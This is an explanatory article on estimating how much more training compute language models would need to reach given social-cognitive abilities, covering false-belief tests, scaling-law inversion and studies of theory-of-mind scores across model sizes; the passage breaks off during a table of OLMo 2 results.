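# How much more compute AI systems would need for social-cognitive abilities

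## What is being estimated, and what counts as compute?

Social-cognitive abilities are those an agent uses to understand, predict or influence other agents. A person uses them to guess why a colleague has gone quiet, or to judge what offer a buyer will accept. Large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment, also show some of these abilities. Larger models tend to do better on tests of these abilities, but making a model larger takes more computation ("compute"). This raises the question of how much more compute an AI system would need to reach a given level of social skill.

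The answer is a compute multiple, the factor by which compute must grow to get from a stated starting model to a stated target. A figure such as "forty times more" is useless without both the starting model and the target. Specifying them takes some psychology and some arithmetic.

### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and use them to predict behaviour. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, someone sees a woman searching through her purse and concludes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in there.

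The usual test goes back to a story that the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told to children and published in 1983. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) retells a version in which a boy called Maxi and his mother put some chocolate in the blue cupboard. While Maxi is at the playground, his mother eats a piece and puts the rest in the green cupboard. The question is where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes home. The right answer is the blue cupboard, because he didn't see his mother move it. A child who answers "green" has reported where the chocolate is, not where Maxi would think it is. A false-belief test is any story of this kind, in which a character misses a change and the question is where the character will look or what the character thinks.

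Wimmer and Perner gave two such stories to children aged three to nine. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds, according to the study's abstract as reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*. Bad memory explains little of this, since when the four- to six-year-olds went wrong, they had forgotten the original location in only about a fifth of cases.

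Later work put the turning point somewhat earlier. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 591 test conditions from 77 reports and found that children get half the questions right at about 44 months. Up to 41 months they do worse than chance because they confidently name the place where the object really is. From 48 months they do better than chance. Results were similar whether the experimenter asked where Maxi would look, what he would think or what he would say. Language models are more sensitive to the wording.

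A child can also get the Maxi question right for a bad reason, such as always naming the first place in the story. To detect this, and to check that the child can follow the story at all, researchers use a true-belief version as a control. The only change is that Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate, so the right answer is the green cupboard. Someone who always names the first place scores 100% on the false-belief stories, 0% on the true-belief stories and 50% overall.

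A wrong answer on a true-belief control story can come from something other than a failure to understand belief. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020), in *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart*, report that three-year-olds pass true-belief tests and fail false-belief ones, while children from about four to seven often do the opposite, and children pass both only at eight to ten. One explanation is that the middle group has no real grasp of belief and uses a shortcut ("people who missed something get it wrong"). Another is that the true-belief question is so trivial that these children suspect a trick. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür tested the two explanations in seven experiments. The difficulty vanished in a version without spoken questions, and under some conditions it vanished when the experimenter announced beforehand that some questions were meant for much younger children. Other changes, such as having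 an ignorant person ask the question, did not help. On balance, these results favour the second explanation, since changing how a question is framed should not give children a concept they lack.

Beliefs can be about other beliefs. Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, use a story about a brother and sister, Murat and Ayla. Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves. Ayla moves it to the toy box, and Murat sees her do it through the window, but she does not notice him. Then their mother, with both children out of the room, moves it again, to the TV stand. There are now three questions with three different answers:

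| Order | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Where is the chocolate? | TV stand |
| First | Where will Murat look for it? | Toy box |
| Second | Where does Ayla think Murat will look? | Drawer |

Children pass second-order tests one to three years after first-order ones. When Arslan and colleagues asked 72 five- and six-year-olds second-order questions, only 17% of the answers were right. Of the wrong answers, 65% were the first-order answer, meaning the children had tracked what one character believed but not what another character thought that belief was. "Theory of mind" is therefore too coarse a target for a compute estimate, because a model might get nearly every question right at one order and almost none at the next.

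The false-belief test is also coarse because it covers only one of the five steps that the OECS entry lists for preschoolers in North America and Europe. Children first grasp that people can want different things, then that people can believe different things, then that someone can be ignorant of a fact, then that someone can hold a false belief, and last that someone can hide an emotion.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, distinguish matching people's answers from arriving at them the way people do. They imagine an engineer who hears that animals prove self-recognition by touching a red dot on their forehead when they see it in a mirror. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera registers a red dot. The robot passes, but we learn nothing about self-recognition from that. Compute estimates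 concern test scores, so at best they predict when a model will match people's answers, not whether it will reach them the way people do. That difference matters most when someone wants to apply a test result to ordinary life.

### Inferring, predicting and influencing

Working out what Maxi believes is one social-cognitive ability. Researchers have also studied how well models influence people and predict what they will say or do.

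The test of belief inference discussed most often below is a set of 192 short passages, which Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) ran on 41 language models in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. The set has twelve scenarios in sixteen versions each, half with a true belief and half with a false one. The versions also vary the wording of the final sentence and the order in which the two locations are mentioned. Each passage has one right answer. People got about 82.7% right, which is a natural target for the models.

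Prediction looks different. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, tested models on three tasks:

- estimating how a demographic group's answers to a World Values Survey question spread over the options;
- predicting the next choice of a participant in a psychology experiment;
- predicting someone's answers in the 2019 round of a long-running American panel study from that person's answers in earlier rounds.

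The survey task has no single right answer. If 60% of a group say yes and 40% say no, a model that assigns all its probability to "yes" picks the most common answer but describes the group badly. Ziems and colleagues therefore track loss before turning to accuracy. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the right continuation or answer, so lower is better.

Measuring influence requires showing people a message and recording how far their opinions or actions shift. The result depends on the audience and the topic as much as on the writer, and there is no equivalent of a perfect test score.

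The three might be expected to rise together, since someone who knows what another person believes can better predict and mislead them. In children they are connected. Wimmer and Perner also asked children what characters like Maxi would tell a friend, and what they would tell a rival who wanted the same object. Children who had answered the belief question correctly also got this one right 85% of the time. The correct answer was that the character would send the friend to the place where the character wrongly believed the object was, and would lie to the rival by naming the other place, where it actually was. The OECS entry also links the age at which children begin to understand false beliefs to their lying and their strategies for persuading others.

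But a connection in children does not imply that the same amount of extra compute improves all three equally in a language model, and the evidence so far suggests it doesn't. Ziems and colleagues found that survey and behaviour prediction mostly improve quickly with scale, while forecasts of people's later lives improve slowly. For persuasion, they cite Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), who observed sharply diminishing returns as models grow. Even if the rates were equal, the scores would still be in different units, with no way to convert a point of accuracy on the Maxi story into a shift in a voter's opinion. A single compute figure for "social skill" would have to average over these differences, and that average would be hard to interpret.

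### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations spent on training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOP per second, which looks confusingly similar in print, measures the speed of a chip.)

Two quantities largely determine the total. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model that training sets. The other is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments of training text that the model processes. The standard approximation is

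C = 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The six has a simple origin. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by some input and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. The training procedure then goes back through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much again, so four more. The formula leaves out some smaller costs, and for models that use only part of their parameters on each token, N should count only the part in use.

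Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is just above the largest budget in the controlled part of the work by Ziems and colleagues, who compared 85 models with budgets between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP.

"A model ten times larger" is ambiguous about compute. Under the formula, a tenfold increase in N raises compute tenfold if the amount of training text stays the same, but a hundredfold if the text also grows tenfold. Trott and colleagues and Kouwenhoven and colleagues both relate test scores to the number of parameters, so converting their results into compute multiples requires an assumption about the amount of training text.

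### Inference compute and post-training

Training happens once, but a model also performs operations each time it produces an answer, called inference compute. Only the first two of the six operations apply, so inference takes roughly 2 × N FLOP for each token the model reads or writes. For the model with 1 billion parameters, a 200-token story with a one-word answer takes about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The model could answer some 300 million such questions before the total matched its training compute. If it first writes out 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the inference compute for that answer rises about elevenfold, while the training compute doesn't change. Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, lists extra inference compute, larger scale and scaffolding (software around a model that lets it work in several steps) as possible sources of better theory of mind. Someone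 who sees only the final score could mistake a gain from inference compute or scaffolding for a gain from scale.

A base model has been trained only to predict text, with no specific training in answering questions. Trott and colleagues therefore end each passage mid-sentence, with something like "John believes the book is in the", and compare the probabilities that the model gives to "box" and "basket". They count the more probable word as the model's answer.

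Most publicly used models have also had post-training, which is any training after text prediction. It can include practice on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards successful answers. The mix varies a good deal, even among models labelled "instruct". Of those that Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested, one had only the first kind of training and others had all three.

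Post-training can raise some social-cognitive scores and lower others, depending on what is being measured. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that it improved accuracy on the false-belief passages. Ziems and colleagues chose base models for their survey work because post-training tends to narrow the spread of a model's answers, and they wanted to predict the spread.

### What every estimate must fix

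An estimate given as a multiple has to specify the starting model. A training run of 1.2 × 10²² FLOP uses 100 times as much compute as the example above, but only 10 times as much as a model trained with 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

An estimate has to name a target score, and equal steps in percentage points can mislead. In the children's data of Wellman and colleagues, the odds of a right answer rise by a factor of 2.94 with each year of age. A child at 50% would therefore reach about 75% a year later and about 90% the year after. If compute acted on a model's odds in a similar way, going from 75% to 90% would take as large a multiple of compute as going from 50% to 75%.

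The test also needs to be fixed, including whether it has true-belief stories, which order of belief it covers, and how much the model may write before it answers. The last of the four is the training method, meaning the kind of training text and any post-training, because changing the method can change the score with little or no change in model size. A complete claim would be something like this: starting from a base model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, reaching 82.7% on the 192 passages would take N times more training compute, with the same kind of text, no post-training, and the model answering immediately.

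## How is a scaling law turned into a compute estimate for one ability?

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss or a score to compute, model size or amount of data. Developers mostly use one to predict the loss from a given amount of compute. To estimate a compute multiple, we have to work in reverse, from a target score to the amount of compute that would produce it. The usual method is to fit one curve that predicts loss on the test from compute and another that predicts accuracy from that loss, then work backwards through both.

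### Fixed-budget experiments

The formula C = 6 × N × D does not determine how to split compute between model size and data. The compute that trained 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens in the earlier example could also train 100 million parameters on 200 billion tokens, or 10 billion parameters on 2 billion tokens. Both alternatives waste compute, because the small model has too few parameters to benefit from so much text and the large one gets too little text to set its parameters well. A compute-optimal model has the split between size and data that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute.

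To find that split, researchers train models of several sizes on the same compute budget and plot each model's loss against its number of parameters. The points form a shallow U, so the researchers fit a parabola to them, take its lowest point, and repeat the process at the next budget. A set of runs that share a budget is called IsoFLOP, meaning equal FLOP.

Meta's Llama team did this before training its 2024 flagship model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports test runs with budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP and models from 40 million to 16 billion parameters. The team extended the trend in the lowest points of the loss curves to the flagship's budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta chose 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens.

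This work is meant to isolate the effect of compute. If the bigger runs had worse splits than the smaller ones, loss would fall too slowly as the budget grew, and the estimated compute multiple would be too high.

The best split of compute between parameters and training text also depends on what the loss measures. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, found that factual questions favoured more parameters and programming tasks favoured more text, even when they matched the share of relevant training text. Changing the text used to measure loss moved the best parameter count by more than 30% at their smallest budget and by more than 10% at the three largest. They didn't test social tasks, so their results don't show whether a false-belief test would favour more parameters or more text. Choosing a somewhat wrong split probably raises the loss only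 slightly, because the U-shaped curve of loss against parameter count is flat near its lowest point, and the Llama team found that it gets flatter as budgets grow.

### Two curves and an inversion

The next step is to measure the compute-optimal models' task loss on questions that test the ability. Task loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer, averaged over the questions. If the right answer is "box" and a model gives it a probability of 37%, the loss on that question is 1.0. At 55% the loss is 0.6, and at 100% it is zero.

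Researchers use loss as an intermediate step because accuracy hides slow progress. Suppose the correct answer to a question is "box". A small model gives "box" a probability of 10% and "basket" 60%, while a larger model gives them 30% and 40%. Both models get the question wrong, but the loss has fallen from 2.3 to 1.2. Accuracy can therefore stay flat across a series of small models while loss falls steadily.

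Fitting a curve to the flat part of the accuracy scores can give very wrong predictions. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve to the two smallest models of a family, which both scored near zero on competition mathematics. The curve predicted close to 100% for the family's 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. To avoid this, they show the models part of a worked solution, so that even small ones get some problems right, and then estimate the score without the hint. That method seems hard to apply to the Maxi story, because its answer is a single word and can't be partly revealed.

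Task loss usually falls along something close to a power law:

L = a × C^(−b)

Here L is task loss, C is training compute, and a and b are numbers the researchers fit to their measurements. The scaling law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, and the exponent b is the line's steepness. If b is 0.10, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by about 0.79.

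The second curve maps loss to accuracy. It is normally a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat near the guessing rate, steep in the middle and flat again near the maximum. A straight line fits almost as well over a short stretch in the middle.

With both curves in hand, someone can choose a target accuracy, find the loss that goes with it and ask how much compute would bring the loss down that far. Writing the power law once for the starting model and once for the target, and dividing one by the other, removes a and leaves

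multiple = (L now / L target)^(1/b)

A hypothetical base model scores 70% on a social-cognitive test, with a task loss of 1.0. The target is 80%, with the same kind of training text and no post-training. In this range, accuracy rises 25 percentage points for each 1.0 drop in loss, so gaining 10 points requires the loss to fall by 0.4, to 0.6. If b is 0.10, the compute multiple is (1.0 / 0.6)¹⁰, or about 165. As a rough check, 100 times the compute would lower the loss to 0.63, so the multiple must be somewhat above 100.

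### From the Llama 3 report to model ladders

The Llama team used these two stages to forecast its flagship's test scores before training it. It first fitted a straight line relating training compute to loss on the correct answers, using only the compute-optimal models from the fixed-budget runs. It then fitted the sigmoid from loss to accuracy, adding the older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute. The forecast was only slightly low on a set of science questions, even though the flagship used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest fixed-budget run.

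Adding Llama 2 was risky because Meta had trained those models on a different mix of text. Combining the models works only if two models with the same task loss have about the same accuracy, however they were trained. This assumption fails for some social tasks. Ziems and colleagues, who used the same two-stage method, found that loss explained more than 40% of the variation in accuracy for only 15 of 24 psychology experiments. Where loss and accuracy are barely related, even a good fit between compute and loss can't show how many times more compute a higher accuracy would need.

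The Llama method is also expensive, since most of the fixed-budget models serve only to locate the bottom of a U. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, skipped that search. They trained a "ladder" of 16 models: four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The whole ladder cost less than 1% of the compute of the two models whose scores they wanted to predict. In place of total compute, their first curve uses size and data separately:

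L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the amount of text grows. E is the loss that neither a larger model nor more text can remove. The second stage is again a sigmoid. To get the roughly 1,400 measurements they fitted it to, Bhagia and colleagues also tested the ladder models partway through training.

Separating N from D matters because many developers train small models on far more text than is compute-optimal. One of the two target models had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, which took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model with about 37 billion parameters on 730 billion tokens. The two models would have different losses, but a formula that contains only C would predict the same loss for both.

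It also means that the extra compute needed depends on how it is divided between a larger model and more training text. If all of it goes to more text, the first term does not change, so the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model cannot fall below A / N^α + E.

The ladder's forecasts were within 2 percentage points on four of eight tests, including Social IQa, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. When Bhagia and colleagues tried to predict accuracy from model size and training data in one step, the average error exceeded 30 points.

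*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports the opposite. Curves fitted directly from compute to accuracy predicted larger models' performance better than two-stage curves did, even though the two-stage curves often fitted the smaller models more closely. The paper's explanation is that the second stage amplifies errors from the first. The two comparisons used different models and formulas, so they don't settle which approach is better in general, but they suggest that a close fit to small models is weak evidence about larger ones.

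### Observational scaling laws

All these methods require training a set of models for the purpose. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead uses existing models. Plotting these models by compute works poorly, because one developer may get much more ability out of 10²² FLOP than another. An observational scaling law therefore uses general benchmark scores in place of compute.

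Ruan and colleagues collected benchmark scores for 77 base models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that one developer trained in much the same way at different sizes. The benchmarks included tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The researchers then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the differences between models. The first component, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%.

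So a single number, S, describes a model's general ability fairly well. The last step is to fit a sigmoid that predicts the score on the task of interest from S. Ruan and colleagues allow more than one component here, but the idea is the same. Because S comes from benchmark scores alone, the fit works even for models whose training compute is secret.

The result so far is a required level of general ability. To turn it into compute, Ruan and colleagues' other finding is needed: within most families, S rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. If S rises by θ for every tenfold increase, then

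multiple = 10^(gain needed in S / θ)

Suppose reaching the target on a task requires one more unit of S. A model family that gains 0.5 units per tenfold increase in compute needs 100 times more compute, and a family that gains 0.4 needs about 320 times more. An observational estimate therefore applies to only one family, and that family may contain only three to five models from which to estimate θ.

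The approach also depends on how closely performance on the task follows general ability. Ziems and colleagues found that general benchmark scores explained 60% of the variation between models in how well they predicted Canadians' survey answers, but only 6% for Pakistanis' answers. To estimate compute, they combined a compute-to-loss curve from the controlled runs with a loss-to-accuracy curve from 35 existing models, some much larger than any in the controlled runs.

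### How errors in the exponent grow

In the invented example, an exponent of 0.10 gave a compute multiple of 165. Lowering the exponent by a fifth, to 0.08, increases the multiple to about 590, while raising it by a fifth, to 0.12, reduces the multiple to about 70. These two estimates differ by a factor of about eight.

The estimates differ this much because the inversion raises the ratio of losses to the power 1/b, which is 10 when b is 0.10 and 12.5 when b is 0.08. The spread is wider for more distant targets. If the target were 72.5% instead of 80%, the loss would only have to fall to 0.9, and the three exponents would give multipliers of 3.7, 2.9 and 2.4, a difference that would rarely matter.

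*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), a paper on preparing training text, describes a fit that allows any exponent from 0.05 to 0.60. These are only limits on the search, and data narrow them a lot. But in the invented example they correspond to compute multiples of about 27,000 and 2.3, so nearly all the information about the exponent has to come from the data. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, the fitted numbers became unreliable when the largest model in the fit had less than about a hundredth of the target's compute.

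Using an exponent from another task is also risky, because exponents vary between tasks. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) predicts accuracy directly from compute and prompt length. Its exponent for compute was 0.40 for common-sense questions, 0.26 for arithmetic and 0.23 for translation. These values can't be used in the inversion above because the formula is different, but they show how much the exponent matters. Doubling the compute term in the paper's formula takes about 6 times as much compute at 0.40 and about 20 times as much at 0.23. These exponents are themselves uncertain, because the models in the fit differed in training compute by only a factor of two.

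An error in the second curve similarly distorts the compute estimate. Across all eight tests and both target models, Bhagia and colleagues' predictions were off by about 4 percentage points on average, which is respectable for a forecast of accuracy. In the invented example, though, 4 points correspond to 0.16 units of loss. Raising the target loss by that much, from 0.6 to 0.76, reduces the compute multiple from 165 to about 16, while lowering it to 0.44 increases the multiple to about 3,700. A method can therefore predict a planned model's score well and still give a poor estimate of the compute needed to reach a chosen score.

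### Loss floors and the choice of curve

A plain power law lets loss fall towards zero for ever. For many tasks that can't be right, because some questions have more than one defensible answer and some wording is unpredictable. The common correction adds an irreducible loss E, the same quantity as in the ladder formula:

L = E + a × C^(−b)

Only the part of the loss above E responds to compute, so the inversion becomes

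multiple = ((L now − E) / (L target − E))^(1/b)

As the target approaches E, the denominator approaches zero and the multiple grows without limit. If the target is at or below E, no amount of compute is enough, at least with that training method.

The floor is hard to measure from small models, whose losses are still far above it. A fit can often explain the same data with a higher floor and a larger exponent, or a lower floor and a smaller exponent. The fairest comparison therefore uses curves that have the same loss and the same slope at the starting model. For the invented model, with a loss of 1.0 now and a target of 0.6, the results are as follows:

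| Curve | Exponent b | Compute multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in log compute | none | about 55 |
| Power law, no floor | 0.10 | about 165 |
| Power law, floor at 0.2 | 0.125 | about 260 |
| Power law, floor at 0.4 | 0.167 | about 730 |
| Power law, floor at 0.5 | 0.20 | about 3,100 |
| Power law, floor at 0.6 | 0.25 | target out of reach |

On the straight line in the first row, the loss falls by 0.23 with every tenfold increase in compute. This line gives the lowest estimate because it ignores diminishing returns in loss. It can't hold indefinitely, because the loss would reach zero at about 22,000 times the starting compute and then become negative.

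These curves are much closer together where the measurements are. At a tenth of the starting compute, the loss is 1.23 on the straight line, 1.26 on the plain power law and 1.29 on the power law with a floor of 0.5. A careful series of fixed-budget runs over several orders of magnitude might show which curve fits best, but a few existing models with different training texts probably would not. With only those models, the researcher would be choosing between 55 and 3,100 by preference for a formula.

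The choice between a straight line and a power law has already affected a published estimate. Ziems and colleagues present their compute law as a power law, but they use a straight line to estimate how much compute would bring the loss on survey questions from Myanmar close to zero. Starting from the best open base model they tested, which had a loss of 0.48, and keeping the training method fixed, they estimate that as little as 83 times the compute would be enough. They calculate this as 10^(0.48/0.25), which assumes that the loss drops by 0.25 with every tenfold increase in compute. A power law never reaches zero, so no multiple of compute would meet that target. For a target loss of 0.05, the straight line gives a multiple of about 50, while a power law with the same starting loss and slope gives about 22,000.

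## How fast do false-belief scores rise with model size?

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski claimed that theory of mind may have emerged spontaneously in language models. He had given false-belief stories to a series of models, and scores rose with model size. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the best at the time, did about as well as nine-year-old children. We could fit a curve to such scores to estimate how much more compute the next improvement would take, but only if the scores measure theory of mind and rise steadily with size. Researchers have disputed both conditions.

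### Small changes to the story

In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. GPT-3.5 had to continue the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", and it gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed the story so that Sam should no longer believe the label, but the model's answer hardly changed. It gave "chocolate" 95% when the bag was transparent, 98% when Sam couldn't read, 97% when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

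Details unrelated to belief also affected the model's answers. When Ullman ended the transparent-bag story with "She loves eating" instead, the model answered correctly, giving "popcorn" a probability of 58%. An earlier version of his paper had reported that the model failed with this ending, and he traced that failure to an extra space in the prompt.

He argues that a few such failures should outweigh many successes. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it probably hasn't learned to multiply.

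Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* that Kosinski's original set also had no true-belief stories. A model that always repeated the label would have got every popcorn-type story right. The researchers added true-belief versions and up to four altered versions of each story, and tested 15 models on six social tasks. Scores fell on the altered stories, and the researchers concluded that the models relied on shallow shortcuts. Kosinski's final paper (2024) covered 11 models. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks in that paper, which Hu and colleagues describe as comparable to six-year-olds.

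The failures are ambiguous too. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the transparent-container story one step at a time and found that models often failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises what is in it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, cites later work in which spelling out such implications removed many of the errors. Hu and colleagues note that people also do worse on the altered stories, though not as badly as the models did. A compute estimate fitted to these stories would therefore partly measure how much compute models need to learn everyday facts about transparent containers.

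### When size didn't help

In *MindGames*, Sileo and Lernould (2023) found no clear benefit from model size on a harder kind of test, which used puzzles generated from a formal logic of knowledge. In one type, several people may have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the others' foreheads but not their own. The model must work out who can know what after a few public announcements. Scores showed no clear trend across four GPT-3 models, with assumed sizes from 350 million to 174 billion parameters. In the Pythia family of open models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, larger models did better when the prompt included five solved examples, but not when it had no examples.

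A much smaller model, with about 44 million parameters, reached 83% after Sileo and Lernould trained it on 11,200 of these puzzles. They suspected it had partly learned shortcuts. Even so, training on the task raised the score more than a 500-fold increase in size did.

The training method also made a large difference in Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. They wrote seven short stories with true-or-false statements about what the characters think, including what they think about each other's thoughts. GPT-4 judged 89% of these statements correctly, against 90% for people. The human figure is the share of statements that the majority judged correctly, so an average individual probably scored lower. Two Google models had 540 billion parameters each and the same text-prediction training, but PaLM scored 59% and Flan-PaLM,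 which also had instruction tuning, scored 84%. GPT-3.5, with 175 billion parameters, scored 52%, which is no better than guessing.

Street and colleagues suggest that the potential for theory of mind may appear between 175 and 540 billion parameters, and that models need instruction tuning to realize it. They note that testing this would require more models of known size. They had five models, and OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4. Even if they are right, a threshold gives no rate of improvement, so we can't use it to estimate how much compute a given gain would require.

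### Forty-one models on the same passages

Trott and colleagues come closest to measuring a rate. They ran their 192 passages on 41 models from five families, all with public parameters and known sizes. They first checked whether each model's answers depended on what the character knew. A model passed if it gave reliably more weight to the object's new location when the character had watched the move than when the character had been away. Only 14 of the 41 models passed.

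The models' average accuracy was 56.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Versions of OLMo 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, had the best score, 74.5%. The human figure of 82.7% comes from 613 people who each completed one passage. Trott and colleagues also gave the 21 instruction-tuned models a question instead of an unfinished sentence, since some might do better with that format. Their average rose from 59.4% to 62%, but the best models didn't improve.

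They then fitted a linear regression to predict accuracy from the logarithms of the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, and from whether the model had instruction tuning. Only the number of parameters had a statistically significant effect. Each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about 8 percentage points, with a standard error of 2 points. Together, the three factors accounted for 44% of the variation in accuracy between models (R² = 0.44).

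Finding no effect of token count is only weak evidence that more training text doesn't help. Models in the same family are often trained on similar amounts of text, so the effect of the amount is hard to separate from the effects of text quality and model design.

More than half of the variation is unexplained, so large exceptions are unsurprising. OLMo 2 13B beat OLMo 2 32B, which is more than twice its size. In an appendix, Trott and colleagues tested seven more models, most with about 70 billion parameters, which scored between 57.8% and 73.4%. At 8 points per tenfold increase in size, going from 13 to 70 billion parameters should add about 6 points, for a score of roughly 80%. These models come from other families, so this isn't a clean test of the slope, but it shows that size alone doesn't guarantee the gain.

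An older comparison supports this. In the group's earlier study, a version of GPT-3 scored about as well on these passages as the best of the 41 models. GPT-3 is usually said to have about 175 billion parameters, more than 13 times as many as OLMo 2 13B, so something other than size must have made up the difference.

### From 8 points to a compute multiple

Trott and colleagues don't give a compute multiple, but one can be calculated from their slope. People scored 82.7 and the best model 74.5, a gap of 8.2 points. At 8 points per tenfold increase in parameters, closing it would take 8.2 / 8 = 1.03 orders of magnitude, or about 11 times as many parameters. That would require about 11 times as much compute with the same amount of text, or about 110 times as much (the square of the unrounded multiple) if the text grew in proportion.

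Going from OLMo 2 13B's 74.5% on the 192 passages to 82.7% would take about 10 times the training compute with the same amount of text, or about 100 times with proportionally more text. Both estimates assume the same kind of text and post-training, and a model that answers immediately.

The lower figure follows more directly from the fit. Because the fit includes token count, the 8 points are the gain from adding parameters while the amount of text stays the same. Training on more text as well would take more compute, and the 8 points don't include any improvement from that text. If the extra text did help, 100 would be too high.

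The estimate also depends on the base of the logarithm. Trott and colleagues write of an "order of magnitude", which means base 10. If they used natural logarithms, often the default in statistical software, the slope would be about 18 points per tenfold increase in parameters, and closing the gap would take only 2.8 times as many parameters. The spread of the scores makes this unlikely. The sample includes the Pythia family, whose smallest model has about 70 million parameters, and the largest models in the sample have 32 billion, a range of up to 2.7 orders of magnitude. Over that range, the scores would span nearly 50 points with a slope of 18 and about 21 points with a slope of 8. The actual scores ran from around the guessing rate of 50% to 74.5%, which fits base 10.

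A larger uncertainty comes from the slope itself. Two standard errors either side of 8 points give a range from 4 to 12:

| Gain per tenfold increase in parameters | Compute multiple, same amount of text | Compute multiple, text grows in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | about 5 | about 23 |
| 8 points | about 11 | about 110 |
| 4 points | about 110 | about 13,000 |

A straight line also ignores that gains usually get harder near the top of a scale. If each doubling of model size instead multiplied the odds of a right answer by the same factor, with the same 8-point slope at the sample's average of 56.4%, closing the gap would take about 33 times the parameters. That would require about 33 times the compute with the same amount of training text, or about 1,100 times if the text grew in proportion to the parameters.

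The choice of starting model affects the estimate more than the factors above. A model at the sample average scores 26.3 points below people, and at 8 points per tenfold increase it would need about 1,900 times as many parameters to match them. Its developer would do much better to copy the training of OLMo 2 13B than to add parameters. However, starting from the best of 41 models probably makes the estimate too low, because the top score in any large group tends to include some luck.

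### The effect of the word "thinks"

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models from six families, ranging from 270 million to 70 billion parameters, on the same 192 passages. Larger models did better overall, as Trott and colleagues also found. The gain came from the false-belief stories, and larger models did worse on the true-belief ones.

The passages end in one of two ways. One version names the character's state of mind ("Ed thinks the keys are in the") and the other describes an action ("Ed goes to get the keys from the"). A reader who understands what Ed knows should give the same answer to both. For the four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of their main phase of text-prediction training, Kouwenhoven and colleagues report these scores, to which the last row adds a simple average:

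| Story and final sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| False belief, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| All passages | 52% | 57% | 64% | 73% |

After "thinks", the 13B model nearly always names the object's previous location, so it answers 94% of the false-belief stories correctly but only 19% of the true-belief ones. After "goes to get", the 7B model almost always names the object's actual location.

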